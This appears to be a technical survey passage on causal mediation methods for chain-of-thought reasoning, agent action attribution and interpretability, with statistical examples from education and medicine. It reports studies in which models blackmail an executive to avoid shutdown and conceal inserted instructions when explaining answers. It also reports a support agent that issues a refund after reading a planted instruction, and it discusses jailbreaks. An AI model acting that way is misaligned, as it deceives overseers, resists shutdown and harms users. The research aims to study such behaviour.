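Tests of necessity start with a complete chain of reasoning and remove something from it. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) erased the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the finished chain did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain did.

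On easier questions, the same operation can have almost no effect. Zaman and Srivastava replaced silent chains with three dots and left the hint in the prompt. Llama-3.3-70B changed its answer on only 1 of 471 OpenbookQA questions with the metadata hint, but Qwen-3-32B did so on 47 of 65 with the black squares.

Measuring the necessary indirect effect requires replacing the chain of thought with the one from the run without the hint. Erasing the chain doesn't measure this effect, just as setting an activation to zero doesn't.

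Researchers also remove only part of the chain. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) explains that cutting a chain short shows whether its beginning is sufficient for the answer, while deleting one step and keeping the rest shows whether that step is necessary.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut chains after every sentence and forced an answer. They kept only chains that had clearly improved the model's output. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. It came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in a Gemma 4 model and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task. They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and counted how often the original answer survived:

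| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

They conclude that the later text has little or no influence on the answer. The truncation test shows that this text is unnecessary, but altering half of its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the model was still using it. The comparison also exaggerates the difference, because in the "before" condition they removed the later text, where the model might have corrected the altered numbers.

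In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal commitment to an answer matched its written reasoning. At each step, they converted hidden states into token probabilities and checked whether the right answer's probability had passed 30%. They then checked whether the text had already stated the answer. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two checks agreed on an average of 61.9% of steps. In most of the mismatches, the internal signal had stopped changing while the model went on writing. Replacing the text of such steps changed accuracy by −0.002, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

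Deleting a single step usually has little effect too. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) attributes this to redundancy, which lets the model recover the answer from other steps. As with the bottle hit by two rocks, a small effect from deleting one step doesn't mean that the step didn't contribute to the answer.

If the model continues writing after a sentence is deleted, the missing idea may come back. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until no later sentence had a similar meaning. They tested this in a fictional scenario where four reasoning models sometimes blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. Sentences about self-preservation, the stated motive, disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the decision. Sentences that formed the plan had a larger effect.

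The effect of a replacement also depends on its wording. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, the rate of blackmail barely changed. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced at that point in the chain had much larger effects. If a handwritten edit changes nothing, the model may simply have ignored a sentence that didn't fit the rest of the chain.

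Other handwritten insertions work very well. Hao, Chen and colleagues (*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, 2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century and inserted an instruction to leave out an item that nearly always appeared. The 45,000 samples covered 50 questions.

| Model | Item included, no insertion | With an absurd reason | With a plausible reason |
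|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models acknowledged the absurd reason, hatred of humans, in only 1.0% to 17.9% of cases, and the plausible one in 14.2% to 70.9%. The experiment shows that text in the chain can control the answer. It doesn't measure how much ordinary chains control answers, because few of them contain a direct order to omit something.

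A more demanding test predicts the specific answer an edit should produce. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses chains of two to six lookups among invented facts. It replaces the intermediate result at one step with a different one and counts a success only if the model gives the answer that the replacement implies. A general disruption might make the model's answer wrong, but it would rarely produce that particular answer.

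The researcher can also leave the words alone and change how the model represents them. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, replaced the hidden states at the chain's positions with states from a run without a chain, one layer at a time. They compared the drop in the answer's log-probability with the drop from patching as many random positions elsewhere:

Mediation index = (drop at chain positions − drop at other positions) / (sum of the two drops)

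Negative values count as zero, as do cases where both drops are tiny. Averaged over layers, the index ranged from 0.123 in a small Phi model to 0.000 in Qwen3-4B. The published rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical, which suggests a copying error. A zero at one layer is weak evidence that the model bypassed the chain because, as Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn, attention may have copied the chain's content to other positions in an earlier layer.

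### Whether the computation is in the text

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should by default study reasoning as a sequence of hidden states, which the written chain of thought only partly reports. One rival hypothesis is that the model reasons through the meaning of the text. Another is that the extra computation helps, whatever the model writes.

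Several findings support the latent view. Probes can detect from hidden states whether an answer will be right before the text reveals it, and some models reason without intermediate text. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, studied models that pass six hidden vectors forward instead of writing sentences. Setting one vector to zero changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers to school mathematics problems in several models, but mostly under 10% of the answers to commonsense questions. Early vectors often influenced late ones directly, whereas in written chains each step mainly influenced the next.

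Written reasoning may also omit important concepts that the model represents internally. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after a chain of thought. Removing these shared features sharply reduced the probability of the direct answer, while removing the same number of other features had almost no effect. Yet the chain of thought didn't always mention the concepts that the shared features represented.

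None of this rules out mediation by text, because text can affect the answer only by changing hidden states. A hidden state that the model needs might have come from reading the chain. To separate the hypotheses, a researcher has to change the text and the hidden states independently. Wang proposes six conditions:

1. An unmodified baseline.
2. A change to the meaning of the text.
3. A control with as much text but without the relevant meaning.
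4. A change to the relevant hidden state.
5. A sham change to the hidden states.
6. More computation without either targeted change.

The text itself matters if condition 2 has an effect that condition 3 lacks, and the hidden state itself matters if condition 4 has an effect that condition 5 lacks. If condition 6 produces most of the same gains, extra computation is the better explanation.

In Wang's experiments, the result depended on the task. On school mathematics, disabling the chosen hidden state lowered the score by 8.6 points more than a sham change did, and restoring it raised the score by 6.3 points more. Keeping the hidden state and corrupting the text gave a score 4.9 points higher than doing the reverse. On questions that required an explicit written plan for retrieving documents, keeping the text and corrupting the hidden state gave the higher score, by 1.9 points. On competition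 mathematics, extra computation gave the best results.

He and colleagues prove a limit on what a model can do without the content of its chain of thought. One forward pass has a fixed number of layers, however long the prompt is. Some problems need a number of successive steps that grows with the input, and any fixed number of passes has an accuracy ceiling on these problems. Writing tokens and reading them back adds more steps. Replacing the chain with anything that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler or a repetition of the question, means accuracy can't exceed the ceiling.

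In the main test case, a model must name the overall result of a long series of rearrangements of five objects, out of 60 possibilities. Without writing down intermediate results, a model can't beat the guessing rate of 1 in 60 on long inputs. Small transformers that learned to write down each intermediate result solved every length tested, from 8 to 128 rearrangements, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased what they had written.

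The theorem doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean, so a necessary chain can still be a misleading explanation. It also doesn't show that text is necessary for questions a single pass can solve, and a large direct effect would be unsurprising for those questions. The theorem does explain why shuffling the sentences was harmless. The model has to write the steps in order, but once they exist it can read the answer from them in one pass. An intervention on a finished chain can therefore miss the effect an early step had on later ones, which is often the effect of interest in an agent.

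### The effect of one action

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that reads a message with a planted instruction, decides to give a refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. The step that issues the refund only carries out an earlier decision. Shah's software returns to a chosen step, samples a new action from the same model, lets the agent continue, and measures how much the chance of a bad outcome changes.

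Repeating an early step also draws a new action at every later step, so an early step with no influence can appear important because the decisive step is redrawn too. Shah therefore assigns responsibility to the latest step whose effect clearly differs from zero. A separate calculation averages each step's contribution over different sets of steps held fixed, which splits the credit between two steps that cause a failure only in combination.

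Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, separates the routes by holding later actions at what they were in the factual run, the one that actually happened. Take the factual action as the baseline and a newly drawn action as the change:

Total effect = outcome with the new action and later actions free to respond − factual outcome

Direct effect = outcome with the new action and later actions held − factual outcome

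Mediated effect = total effect − direct effect

The remainder is what flowed through later decisions, and it is the necessary indirect effect.

A planted chain with four steps shows the calculation. Steps 0 and 2 are coin flips that affect nothing. Step 1 is a retrieval that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. Step 3 is a tool call that copies the retrieval if a random number u is below 0.9 and does the opposite otherwise. The outcome is

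Y = 0.5 × (step 1) + 0.5 × (step 3)

In the factual run, the retrieval returned 1 and u was 0.77, so the tool call was also 1 and Y was 1. If we redraw the retrieval, half the time it is still 1 and nothing changes. Otherwise it is 0, and because u is still 0.77, the tool call copies the 0 and Y falls to 0. The average outcome is 0.5, so the total effect is −0.5. If we redraw the retrieval but hold the tool call at 1, a retrieval of 0 gives Y = 0.5, so the average outcome is 0.75 and the direct effect is −0.25. The tool call mediates the remaining −0.25.

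| Step | Total effect, fresh draws later | Total effect, same draws later | Direct | Mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2, no influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

When the later steps use fresh random draws, redoing step 0 also redoes the retrieval, so the two have the same total effect. Mahale proves that this happens on every run of the chain, so more sampling would not distinguish them. Reusing the later steps' random draws fixes the problem, because a step with no influence then leaves every later action unchanged and has an effect of exactly zero.

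However, a step can still have influence when its total effect is exactly zero. In one run in ten, u is 0.9 or more and the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval. If the retrieval returned 1, the tool call gave 0 and Y was 0.5. Changing the retrieval to 0 changes the tool call to 1 and leaves Y at 0.5, because the direct effect of −0.25 and the mediated effect of +0.25 cancel.

The mediated share is also misleading when the direct and mediated effects have opposite signs. Mahale changes the outcome to Y = 0.2 × (step 1) − 0.8 × (step 3). In the original run, redrawing the retrieval now has a direct effect of −0.10 and a mediated effect of +0.40. The total is +0.30, so the mediated share is 133%. This pattern could occur when a retrieval supports approving a loan but also leads to an objection at a later check. Reporting the two effects separately avoids the problem.

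The direct effect also has a weakness, because the actions held fixed may be ones the agent would rarely take. After a retrieval of 0, the tool call would give 1 only one time in ten.

### Sharing random draws between different contexts

Reusing draws is harder with a language model because a changed action alters the text that every later step reads. Suppose a model chooses among actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the factual run, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 after the change. With independent draws, the two runs choose the same action only 35% of the time.

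Sampling software can lay the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and pick the action whose interval contains a random number. If both runs use the same number, they agree 80% of the time. They don't reach the maximum of 90%, because the shift from A to C also moves B's interval. To reach it, the software can keep the factual action with probability

min(1, new probability / old probability)

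and otherwise choose among the actions that became more likely. This needs an extra forward pass at each step to recover the old probabilities. The gain can be large. For a fixed difference between the two distributions, Mahale's simulations gave 82% agreement with this method for every vocabulary size, while agreement with a shared number fell as low as 0.4% for vocabularies of up to 100,000 tokens.

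These methods can also give different effects for an individual run. Suppose the tool call in the planted chain instead gives 1 when u is below 0.9 after a retrieval of 1, and when u is below 0.1 after a retrieval of 0. The probabilities are unchanged. But in a run with a retrieval of 1 and u = 0.95, the tool call now gives 0 whatever the retrieval gives, so the total effect is −0.25 instead of zero. Averaged over all runs with a retrieval of 1, the total effect is −0.45 under either rule. As with the two models that no experiment could tell apart, the probabilities alone don't determine how the same case would have responded to both conditions.

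*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) keeps the observed action wherever the agent's state matches the factual run and draws a new one wherever the state differs, which avoids sharing draws. In the planted chain, this gives steps 0 and 2 an effect of zero, provided the state includes only what each step uses. A language model's state is normally its whole transcript, so changing any word would mean redrawing every later action, which would bring back the original problem.

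Even an unchanged run can be hard to reproduce. Mahale cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 completions of one prompt, with random sampling switched off, produced 80 different texts because the server's calculations varied slightly with the number of requests it was handling. An effect smaller than the variation between unmodified replays is therefore not evidence that an action mattered.

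Replays also need tools that can safely run again. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools so that replays don't repeat real refunds or deletions.

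## Estimating mediated effects from recorded data

A researcher who has only recorded data can't compute Y(x1, M(x0)) for any individual case, because the case can't be rerun. A company with logs of past conversations, for example, can't put its users through them again. The researcher has to estimate the average of Y(x1, M(x0)) by comparing different cases, which is valid only under certain assumptions.

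### The assumptions

Let C stand for recorded background variables, such as a pupil's age and earlier grades. The standard method requires five things to hold among cases with the same C:

1. **No hidden common cause of input and output.** *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) considers usage logs in which an unrecorded fact about the user affects both the choice of language model and the outcome. For example, experts might choose a stronger model and also make better use of any answer.
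2. **No hidden common cause of input and mediator.** In an example from Pearl's 2014 article, pupils who like studying on their own may be more likely both to join a school programme and to do homework.
3. **No hidden common cause of mediator and output.** Motivated pupils may do more homework and also score higher in exams for other reasons.
4. **No common cause of mediator and output that the input itself affects.** The programme might make pupils more interested in the subject, which leads to more homework and also helps them in class.
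5. **Independence across counterfactual worlds.** The value the mediator would have had under x0 must carry no information about the outcome under x1 with the mediator set to some fixed value.

The data must also contain the relevant combinations of input, mediator and background, a condition called positivity. If everyone in the programme does two hours of homework, the records can't show how they would score after one hour.

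Assigning the programme at random guarantees the first two assumptions but not the third. Caleb Miles points out in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* that assigning homework at random as well would guarantee the third, but would also remove the programme's effect on homework, which is part of what the researcher wants to measure.

An invented example shows how much damage a hidden cause can do in a randomised trial. Let X be the programme, assigned by coin flip, and U a pupil's unrecorded motivation, with

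M = X + U, Y = U

Neither the programme nor homework affects the score, so the mediated and direct effects are both zero. But U equals M − X, so a regression of Y on X and M fits the data perfectly with Y = M − X, giving a mediated effect of 1 and a direct effect of −1. This happens because, among pupils who do the same amount of homework, those in the programme are less motivated. As Pearl explains, adjusting for the mediator in a regression only matches cases with equal mediator values and doesn't disable the path through the mediator. The matched cases may then differ in other ways.

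In the fourth assumption, interest in the subject is a recanting witness, so recording it doesn't solve the problem. Further restrictions can make the effect recoverable. Díaz (2022), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, gives the restriction that the treatment never raises interest for some people and lowers it for others. *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (2026) discusses the restriction that the input and the mediator don't interact, which is strong and would also make the necessary and sufficient effects equal.

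### Independence across worlds

Suppose one experiment sets both the input and the mediator, which gives the average of Y(x1, m) for each m. A second experiment sets only the input, to x0, which gives the distribution of M(x0). Steen and Vansteelandt describe independence across worlds as the missing link that lets a researcher combine the two results.

The combination can fail even if the other four assumptions hold. In an invented example, half of patients have an enzyme when untreated. A drug redistributes the enzyme at random, so each treated patient has a 50% chance of having it, whether or not they would have had it untreated. The drug cures only patients who have the enzyme during treatment and would also have had it untreated. Nobody recovers without the drug.

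The drug cures 25% of patients. It would cure 50% if it did not change anyone's enzyme, so the necessary indirect effect is 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25. Combining the two experiments underestimates that 50%. Among treated patients, forcing the enzyme to be present cures 50%, and forcing it to be absent cures none. Half of untreated patients have the enzyme, so the estimated cure rate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the estimated necessary indirect effect is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

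No experiment can rule out this error in general, because nobody can treat a patient and also see the mediator value the same patient would have had untreated. Researchers disagree about whether to accept the assumption. It follows from Pearl's usual model, in which every equation has its own independent source of noise. Robins's model restricts only variables that can occur together under one intervention, so it doesn't imply the assumption. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) gives a practical example in which the assumption fails even though the treatment affects no common cause of the mediator and the outcome.

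A suitable measurement before treatment would remove the difficulty. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* gives the example of a programme that chlorinates drinking water, with bacteria at the household tap as the mediator. If upstream contamination determined exactly which taps would have bacteria without chlorine, measuring it would reveal M(x0) even for treated households. The paper doesn't claim that such measurements are available in most settings.

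### The mediation formula

Under the five assumptions,

average of Y(x1, M(x0)) = Σ_c Σ_m E(Y | x1, m, c) × P(m | x0, c) × P(c)

where E(Y | x1, m, c) is the average recorded outcome among cases with those values. Everything on the right can come from records. Pearl calls the resulting expressions for the effects the Mediation Formula:

Necessary = Σ_c Σ_m E(Y | x1, m, c) × [P(m | x1, c) − P(m | x0, c)] × P(c)

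Sufficient = Σ_c Σ_m E(Y | x0, m, c) × [P(m | x1, c) − P(m | x0, c)] × P(c)

The bracketed term is the input's effect on the mediator. The two lines differ only in the input value at which they measure the mediator's effect on the outcome. The earlier figures for the drug and the enzyme, 0.14 and 0.035, come from this calculation without background variables.

With many background variables or a continuous mediator, two regressions replace the sums:

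1. Among the x1 cases, fit a model that predicts Y from M and C.
2. Use it to predict an outcome for each x0 case from that case's own M and C. Regress these predictions on C, and average the fitted values over everyone in the data.

The result estimates the average of Y(x1, M(x0)). Subtracting it from the estimated average of Y(x1) gives the necessary effect. Swapping x0 and x1 in both steps gives the average of Y(x0, M(x1)), from which the sufficient effect can be calculated. If the input was random, a plain average of the predictions is enough in step 2.

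Miles applies the formula to HIV patients in Nigeria who took one of two drug combinations. The mediator was how regularly they took their pills, and the outcome was whether treatment failed to suppress the virus. The estimated necessary effect was 0.14 percentage points and was not statistically significant. Even a precise estimate would be doubtful, because toxicity may differ between the two combinations and affect both pill-taking and treatment failure, which would violate the fourth assumption.

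### Weighting and doubly robust estimation

The regression method gives wrong answers if the outcome model has the wrong form. Weighting needs no outcome model. It takes the treated cases and weights them until the mediator is distributed as it is without treatment. In the enzyme trial, 75% of treated and 40% of untreated patients had the enzyme. Treated patients with the enzyme therefore get a weight of 0.40/0.75 = 0.53, and those without it get 0.60/0.25 = 2.4. The weighted recovery rate is

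0.75 × 0.53 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 2.4 × 0.40 = 0.56

which is the same Y(x1, M(x0)) as before. If the input wasn't random, each case's weight is also divided by its probability of receiving x1. Weighting depends on correct models of the input and the mediator, and a few cases with rare combinations can receive enormous weights and dominate the result.

Doubly robust estimators combine the two methods. For the average of Y(x1), let g(C) be the outcome a regression predicts under x1 and p(C) the probability of receiving x1. The estimator is the average over all cases of

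g(C) + [1 if the case received x1, otherwise 0] / p(C) × (Y − g(C))

Suppose the true average is 0.7, but the regression predicts 0.5 for everyone. If half the cases received x1 at random, their prediction errors average 0.2. The correction counts each of these errors twice and the other half of the cases as zero, so it averages 0.2 and raises the estimate to 0.7. If the regression is right, the errors average zero and a wrong p(C) does not bias the estimate. Estimators for mediated effects also need a model of the mediator. They are called "multiply robust" because any of several combinations of correct models is enough for a correct estimate.

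Yu, Ge and Elwert (2024), in *When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues*, pair such estimators with flexible machine-learning models. These models can fit noise in their training data, so the researchers use cross-fitting, in which models trained on one part of the data make predictions for the other. The estimate is an average of one contribution per case, so its 95% interval can be calculated from the standard deviation of those contributions, as for an average over pairs of prompts. For the plain two-step regression, a researcher can draw new samples of cases from the data with replacement, repeat both steps on each sample, and take the range of the middle 95% of results as the interval.

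None of these methods protects against a hidden common cause. With enough data, the interval becomes very narrow around the wrong number.

### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to change the conclusion. One approach that *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (2026) describes uses the correlation, ρ, between the unexplained parts of the mediator and the outcome. In a linear model with a randomised input, the mediator's true coefficient is

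b = (estimated b) − (s_Y / s_M) × ρ / √(1 − ρ²)

where s_Y and s_M are the standard deviations of what the two regressions leave unexplained.

Suppose the input raises the mediator by 0.5, the estimated b is 0.4, and both standard deviations are 1. The estimated indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. It falls to about 0.10 if ρ is 0.2 and to zero if ρ is 0.37. The researcher can't estimate ρ from the data, so they have to judge whether a correlation of 0.37 is plausible. One way is to leave out a recorded variable, such as earlier grades, and measure how much correlation this creates. Other methods drop the linear model, but the researcher still has to guess how strongly the hidden cause affects the mediator and the outcome.

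### Bounds

Another option is to drop an assumption and report every value the data still allow. In the enzyme trial, treated patients recover 80% of the time with the enzyme and 40% without it, and 40% of untreated patients have it. If we don't assume independence across worlds, the 40% who would have the enzyme without treatment might all be patients it would help, or they might include as many as possible of the patients it wouldn't help. These two extremes put the average of Y(x1, M(x0)) between 0.20 and 0.80, whereas the formula gave 0.56. The necessary effect is then between −0.10 and 0.50, so its sign is unknown.

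Zhou and Sun (2026), in *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records*, derive bounds for one recorded case. In their simplest example, a chain X → M → Y, all three events happened, and the question is whether Y would have happened without X. M occurs in 60% of cases with X and 30% without it. Y occurs in 80% of cases with M and 20% without it.

Since M occurred with X, this case is among the 60%. At most 30% of all cases would have M without X, so the chance that this one would is at most 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. By the same reasoning, the chance that Y would have happened without M is at most 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The chance that Y would have happened without X is therefore at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, and it could be as low as zero. The probability that removing X would have prevented Y is therefore between 0.375 and 1. If no cause ever prevents its own effect, this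 probability is exactly 0.375.

The method also covers mediated effects. In a simulated reactor, a cooling fault changes the temperature, which affects both the pressure and the severity of a shutdown. Temperature is thus a common cause of the kind the fourth assumption forbids, so the mediation formula doesn't apply to pressure. For one severe shutdown, taking a working valve as x0 and the fault as x1, Zhou and Sun obtain these bounds:

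| Effect of the fault | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.674 | 0.972 |
| Necessary, through pressure | 0.240 | 0.463 |
| Sufficient, through pressure | 0.069 | 0.236 |

The last two ranges don't overlap, so the necessary effect is larger than the sufficient one in every model that fits the probabilities.

Bounds can be much less informative on real data. Using an American health survey of 5,530 adults, Zhou and Sun asked how far physical inactivity accounted for the most severe category of hypertension history in people with a particular record. The bounds ran from 0.013 to 1. Bounds also have sampling error, and the ordinary resampling method can fail because small changes in the data can alter which extreme case sets the limit. A refined method covered the full range in 93.6% of simulated reactor datasets with 500 cases, and in about 95% of larger ones.

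These bounds can be computed without knowing how the same case would respond to different inputs, but they require every variable in the graph to be recorded and the variables' sources of noise to be independent. They therefore don't account for hidden common causes.

### Randomised interventional effects

Some researchers change the question instead. They replace M(x0) with G(x0), a random draw from the mediator values that similar cases would have under x0. The interventional version of the necessary effect is

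Y(x1, G(x1)) − Y(x1, G(x0))

A pupil in the programme would do the amount of homework that a randomly chosen similar pupil would do without it. Estimating this doesn't require independence across worlds, and it allows a common cause L that the input affects, provided the data record L:

average of Y(x1, G(x0)) = Σ E(Y | x1, m, l, c) × P(l | x1, c) × P(m | x0, c) × P(c)

where the sum runs over c, l and m. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (2026) extends the approach to cases where L is unmeasured. The direct and indirect versions generally don't add up to the ordinary total effect, because shuffling the mediator among people changes the outcome even when its overall distribution stays the same.

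Miles argues that any measure of mediation should be zero if nobody has a mediated effect, and that this one isn't. His counterexample has two groups. With each group making up half the population and convenient probabilities filled in, it looks like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that M = 1 under x1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that M = 1 under x0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Outcome under x1 | 1 | Same as M |
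| Outcome under x0 | 0 | Same as M |

In Group A the treatment changes the mediator, but the mediator doesn't affect the outcome. In Group B the mediator determines the outcome, but the treatment doesn't change anyone's mediator, so nobody in either group has a mediated effect.

The random draw is taken from the whole population, where M is 1 for 90% of people under x1 and 50% under x0. Drawing from the x0 values instead of the x1 values lowers Group B's average outcome under treatment from 0.9 to 0.5 and leaves Group A's at 1. The interventional effect is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Miles can bring this effect as close as desired to 0.25 or −0.25 by varying the probabilities.

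VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen anticipated such a case in 2017 and called it extremely unusual, because it requires that no one have both a mediator that responds to treatment and an outcome that responds to the mediator. Miles replies that ruling this out is a further assumption, and that even then the interventional effect can have the wrong sign. Suppose Group A is 50% of people, Group B is 40%, and in the remaining 10% the treatment switches the mediator on and the outcome follows the mediator. If we also swap the 0.9s and 0.1 in the table, the true necessary effect is 0.10 but the interventional effect is −0.15.

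Yu and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no mediator and a randomised treatment, the true necessary effect minus the interventional one equals the covariance, across people, between the treatment's effect on the mediator and the mediator's effect on the outcome under treatment. The two measures therefore agree if people whose mediator responds more to treatment are neither more nor less sensitive to the mediator. In the original counterexample, the covariance is −0.20.

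Yu and colleagues also propose a partial test. If the ordinary total effect differs from the interventional total, at least one interventional effect must differ from its natural counterpart. Equal totals wouldn't prove that the effects agree, since differences in the direct and indirect parts can cancel. They tried the test on a housing experiment that gave American families vouchers to leave poor neighbourhoods, with neighbourhood poverty and number of moves as the mediators and mental health as the outcome. The ordinary total was 0.084 and the interventional total was 0.002. They call these estimates purely illustrative because they lacked the restricted data. The article prints two different intervals for the gap, although both exclude zero.

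Another defence of interventional effects is that they are useful for policy. Someone studying health disparities may want to know how outcomes would change if a disadvantaged group had the same distribution of schooling as an advantaged one, regardless of the mechanism in each individual. Miles accepts this use and objects only to calling the result mediation. According to Yu and colleagues, a review of 16 applied studies found that all of them blurred this distinction.

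Díaz's response is a different measure that passes a version of Miles's test for each path. It substitutes random noise for the information about the treatment that travels along a path, then records how the relation between treatment and outcome changes. This resembles an experiment in which researchers send employers CVs with randomly chosen names, which changes what the employer learns about an applicant but not the applicant. The measure can still be estimated when the treatment affects a recorded common cause. But it describes how strongly variables depend on one another and doesn't predict the result of any action.

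### Splitting the treatment

Separable effects avoid nested counterfactuals by treating the input as two components, as with nicotine-free cigarettes. One component, X_M, affects the outcome only through the mediator, and the other, X_Y, affects it only in other ways. The separable counterpart of the necessary effect is

Y(X_M = 1, X_Y = 1) − Y(X_M = 0, X_Y = 1)

*Evaluating causal indirect effects when mediators are left-censored* (2026) divides an antiviral treatment in this way into a part that reduces the amount of virus and a part that affects survival by other means. If the separation holds, the mediation formula gives the mediated effect from existing data. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026) notes that the separation, unlike independence across worlds, is testable in principle because a future trial could give the components separately.

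Separable effects are useful only when the treatment can be meaningfully split into parts that act through different paths. A vaccine may have one ingredient that produces immunity and another that causes side effects, but nobody knows how to split a school programme into a part that affects only homework and a part that affects everything except homework. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) therefore rejects separable effects as a universal substitute for natural effects.

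### Conversation topic and toxic output

Confounding can still occur when a researcher has access to the whole network, if the analysis compares recorded runs instead of changing activations. *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) looked for the MLPs responsible for toxic answers in two small language models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini. The paper argues that the topic of a conversation affects both the prompt and how likely the answer is to be toxic. An MLP that responds to politics could then look responsible for toxicity only because political conversations turn toxic more often.

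The researchers recorded each MLP's activations while the models completed prompts from a public dataset. GPT-4 labelled about 7.5% of Bloomz's answers and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. The researchers grouped the prompts into three topics by similarity and used weighting to estimate the sufficient indirect effect through each MLP, with and without adjustment for topic. With the adjustment, the effect was spread more evenly across the MLPs, especially in Bloomz, which gives developers less reason to expect that disabling a few MLPs would remove toxicity.

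The evidence is preliminary. The experiment compared the weighting method with and without topic, so it doesn't show that activation patching would have given the wrong answer. Adjusting for three broad topics may leave much of the confounding in place, and the researchers hadn't yet disabled any MLPs to see whether toxicity fell. Positivity is also a problem, because a prompt completely determines the activations it produces and no other prompt may produce the same ones. The researchers compressed the prompts and activations to 25 dimensions each to make overlap more likely, and capped extreme values.

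Patching an activation between two prompts avoids hidden confounding because the researcher sets the activation directly. But if one prompt is about politics and the other about gardening, the resulting effect, though exact, still combines the influence of topic with that of whatever else makes an answer toxic. Separating the two requires pairs of prompts on the same topic.

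## Checking whether the explanation holds

A patched run gives an exact effect for one pair of prompts, one component and one replacement value. Explanations are usually broader claims, for instance that a head is *the* mechanism for a task or that it represents a concept, and these can be false even when the measurement is right.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by Pearl's causal hierarchy, which ranks questions by the evidence needed to answer them. Its running example is a model that refuses harmful requests but sometimes complies with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around its refusals.

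| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | A classifier can read refusal from this layer | Whether the model uses the information |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
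| Counterfactual | Would different activations have produced a refusal on this particular jailbreak? | The change would have caused a refusal in this run | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

They applied these levels to 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. About half of the claims could be read as saying more than the evidence supported. The raters judged claims by their verbs, such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure measures ambiguous wording more than wrong results.

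Researchers often patch a set of components, see the output shift, and call the set the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues object that this shows only that the change is sufficient to shift the output, not that the components are necessary or unique. A component can have a large sufficient effect but a much smaller necessary effect, as the name mover head L9H9 does in GPT-2 small.

They also argue that necessity is a counterfactual claim about a specific input, which evidence from interventions can't establish. Necessity does concern a specific input, and an average effect doesn't show whether a component was necessary for any one prompt. Interventions can't establish such claims about individual patients, but they can for a deterministic network. As Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, researchers can compute a component's effect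 exactly for a fixed input and a fixed corruption. Noising therefore tests necessity for each prompt, if the researcher keeps the individual results.

The warning still applies in other ways. Joshi and colleagues' formula for necessity sets the component to zero, so it doesn't measure the necessary indirect effect. The result also depends on whether backup components are allowed to respond. Testing a single component can't show that it is unique. If the proposed mediator is a concept such as honesty, the researcher first has to establish which activations represent it.

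### States the network never produces

Y(x1, M(x0)) pairs one input with a mediator value from another, so patching can put the network in a state that no real prompt produces. The effect still matches its definition, but it may not explain how the network normally works.

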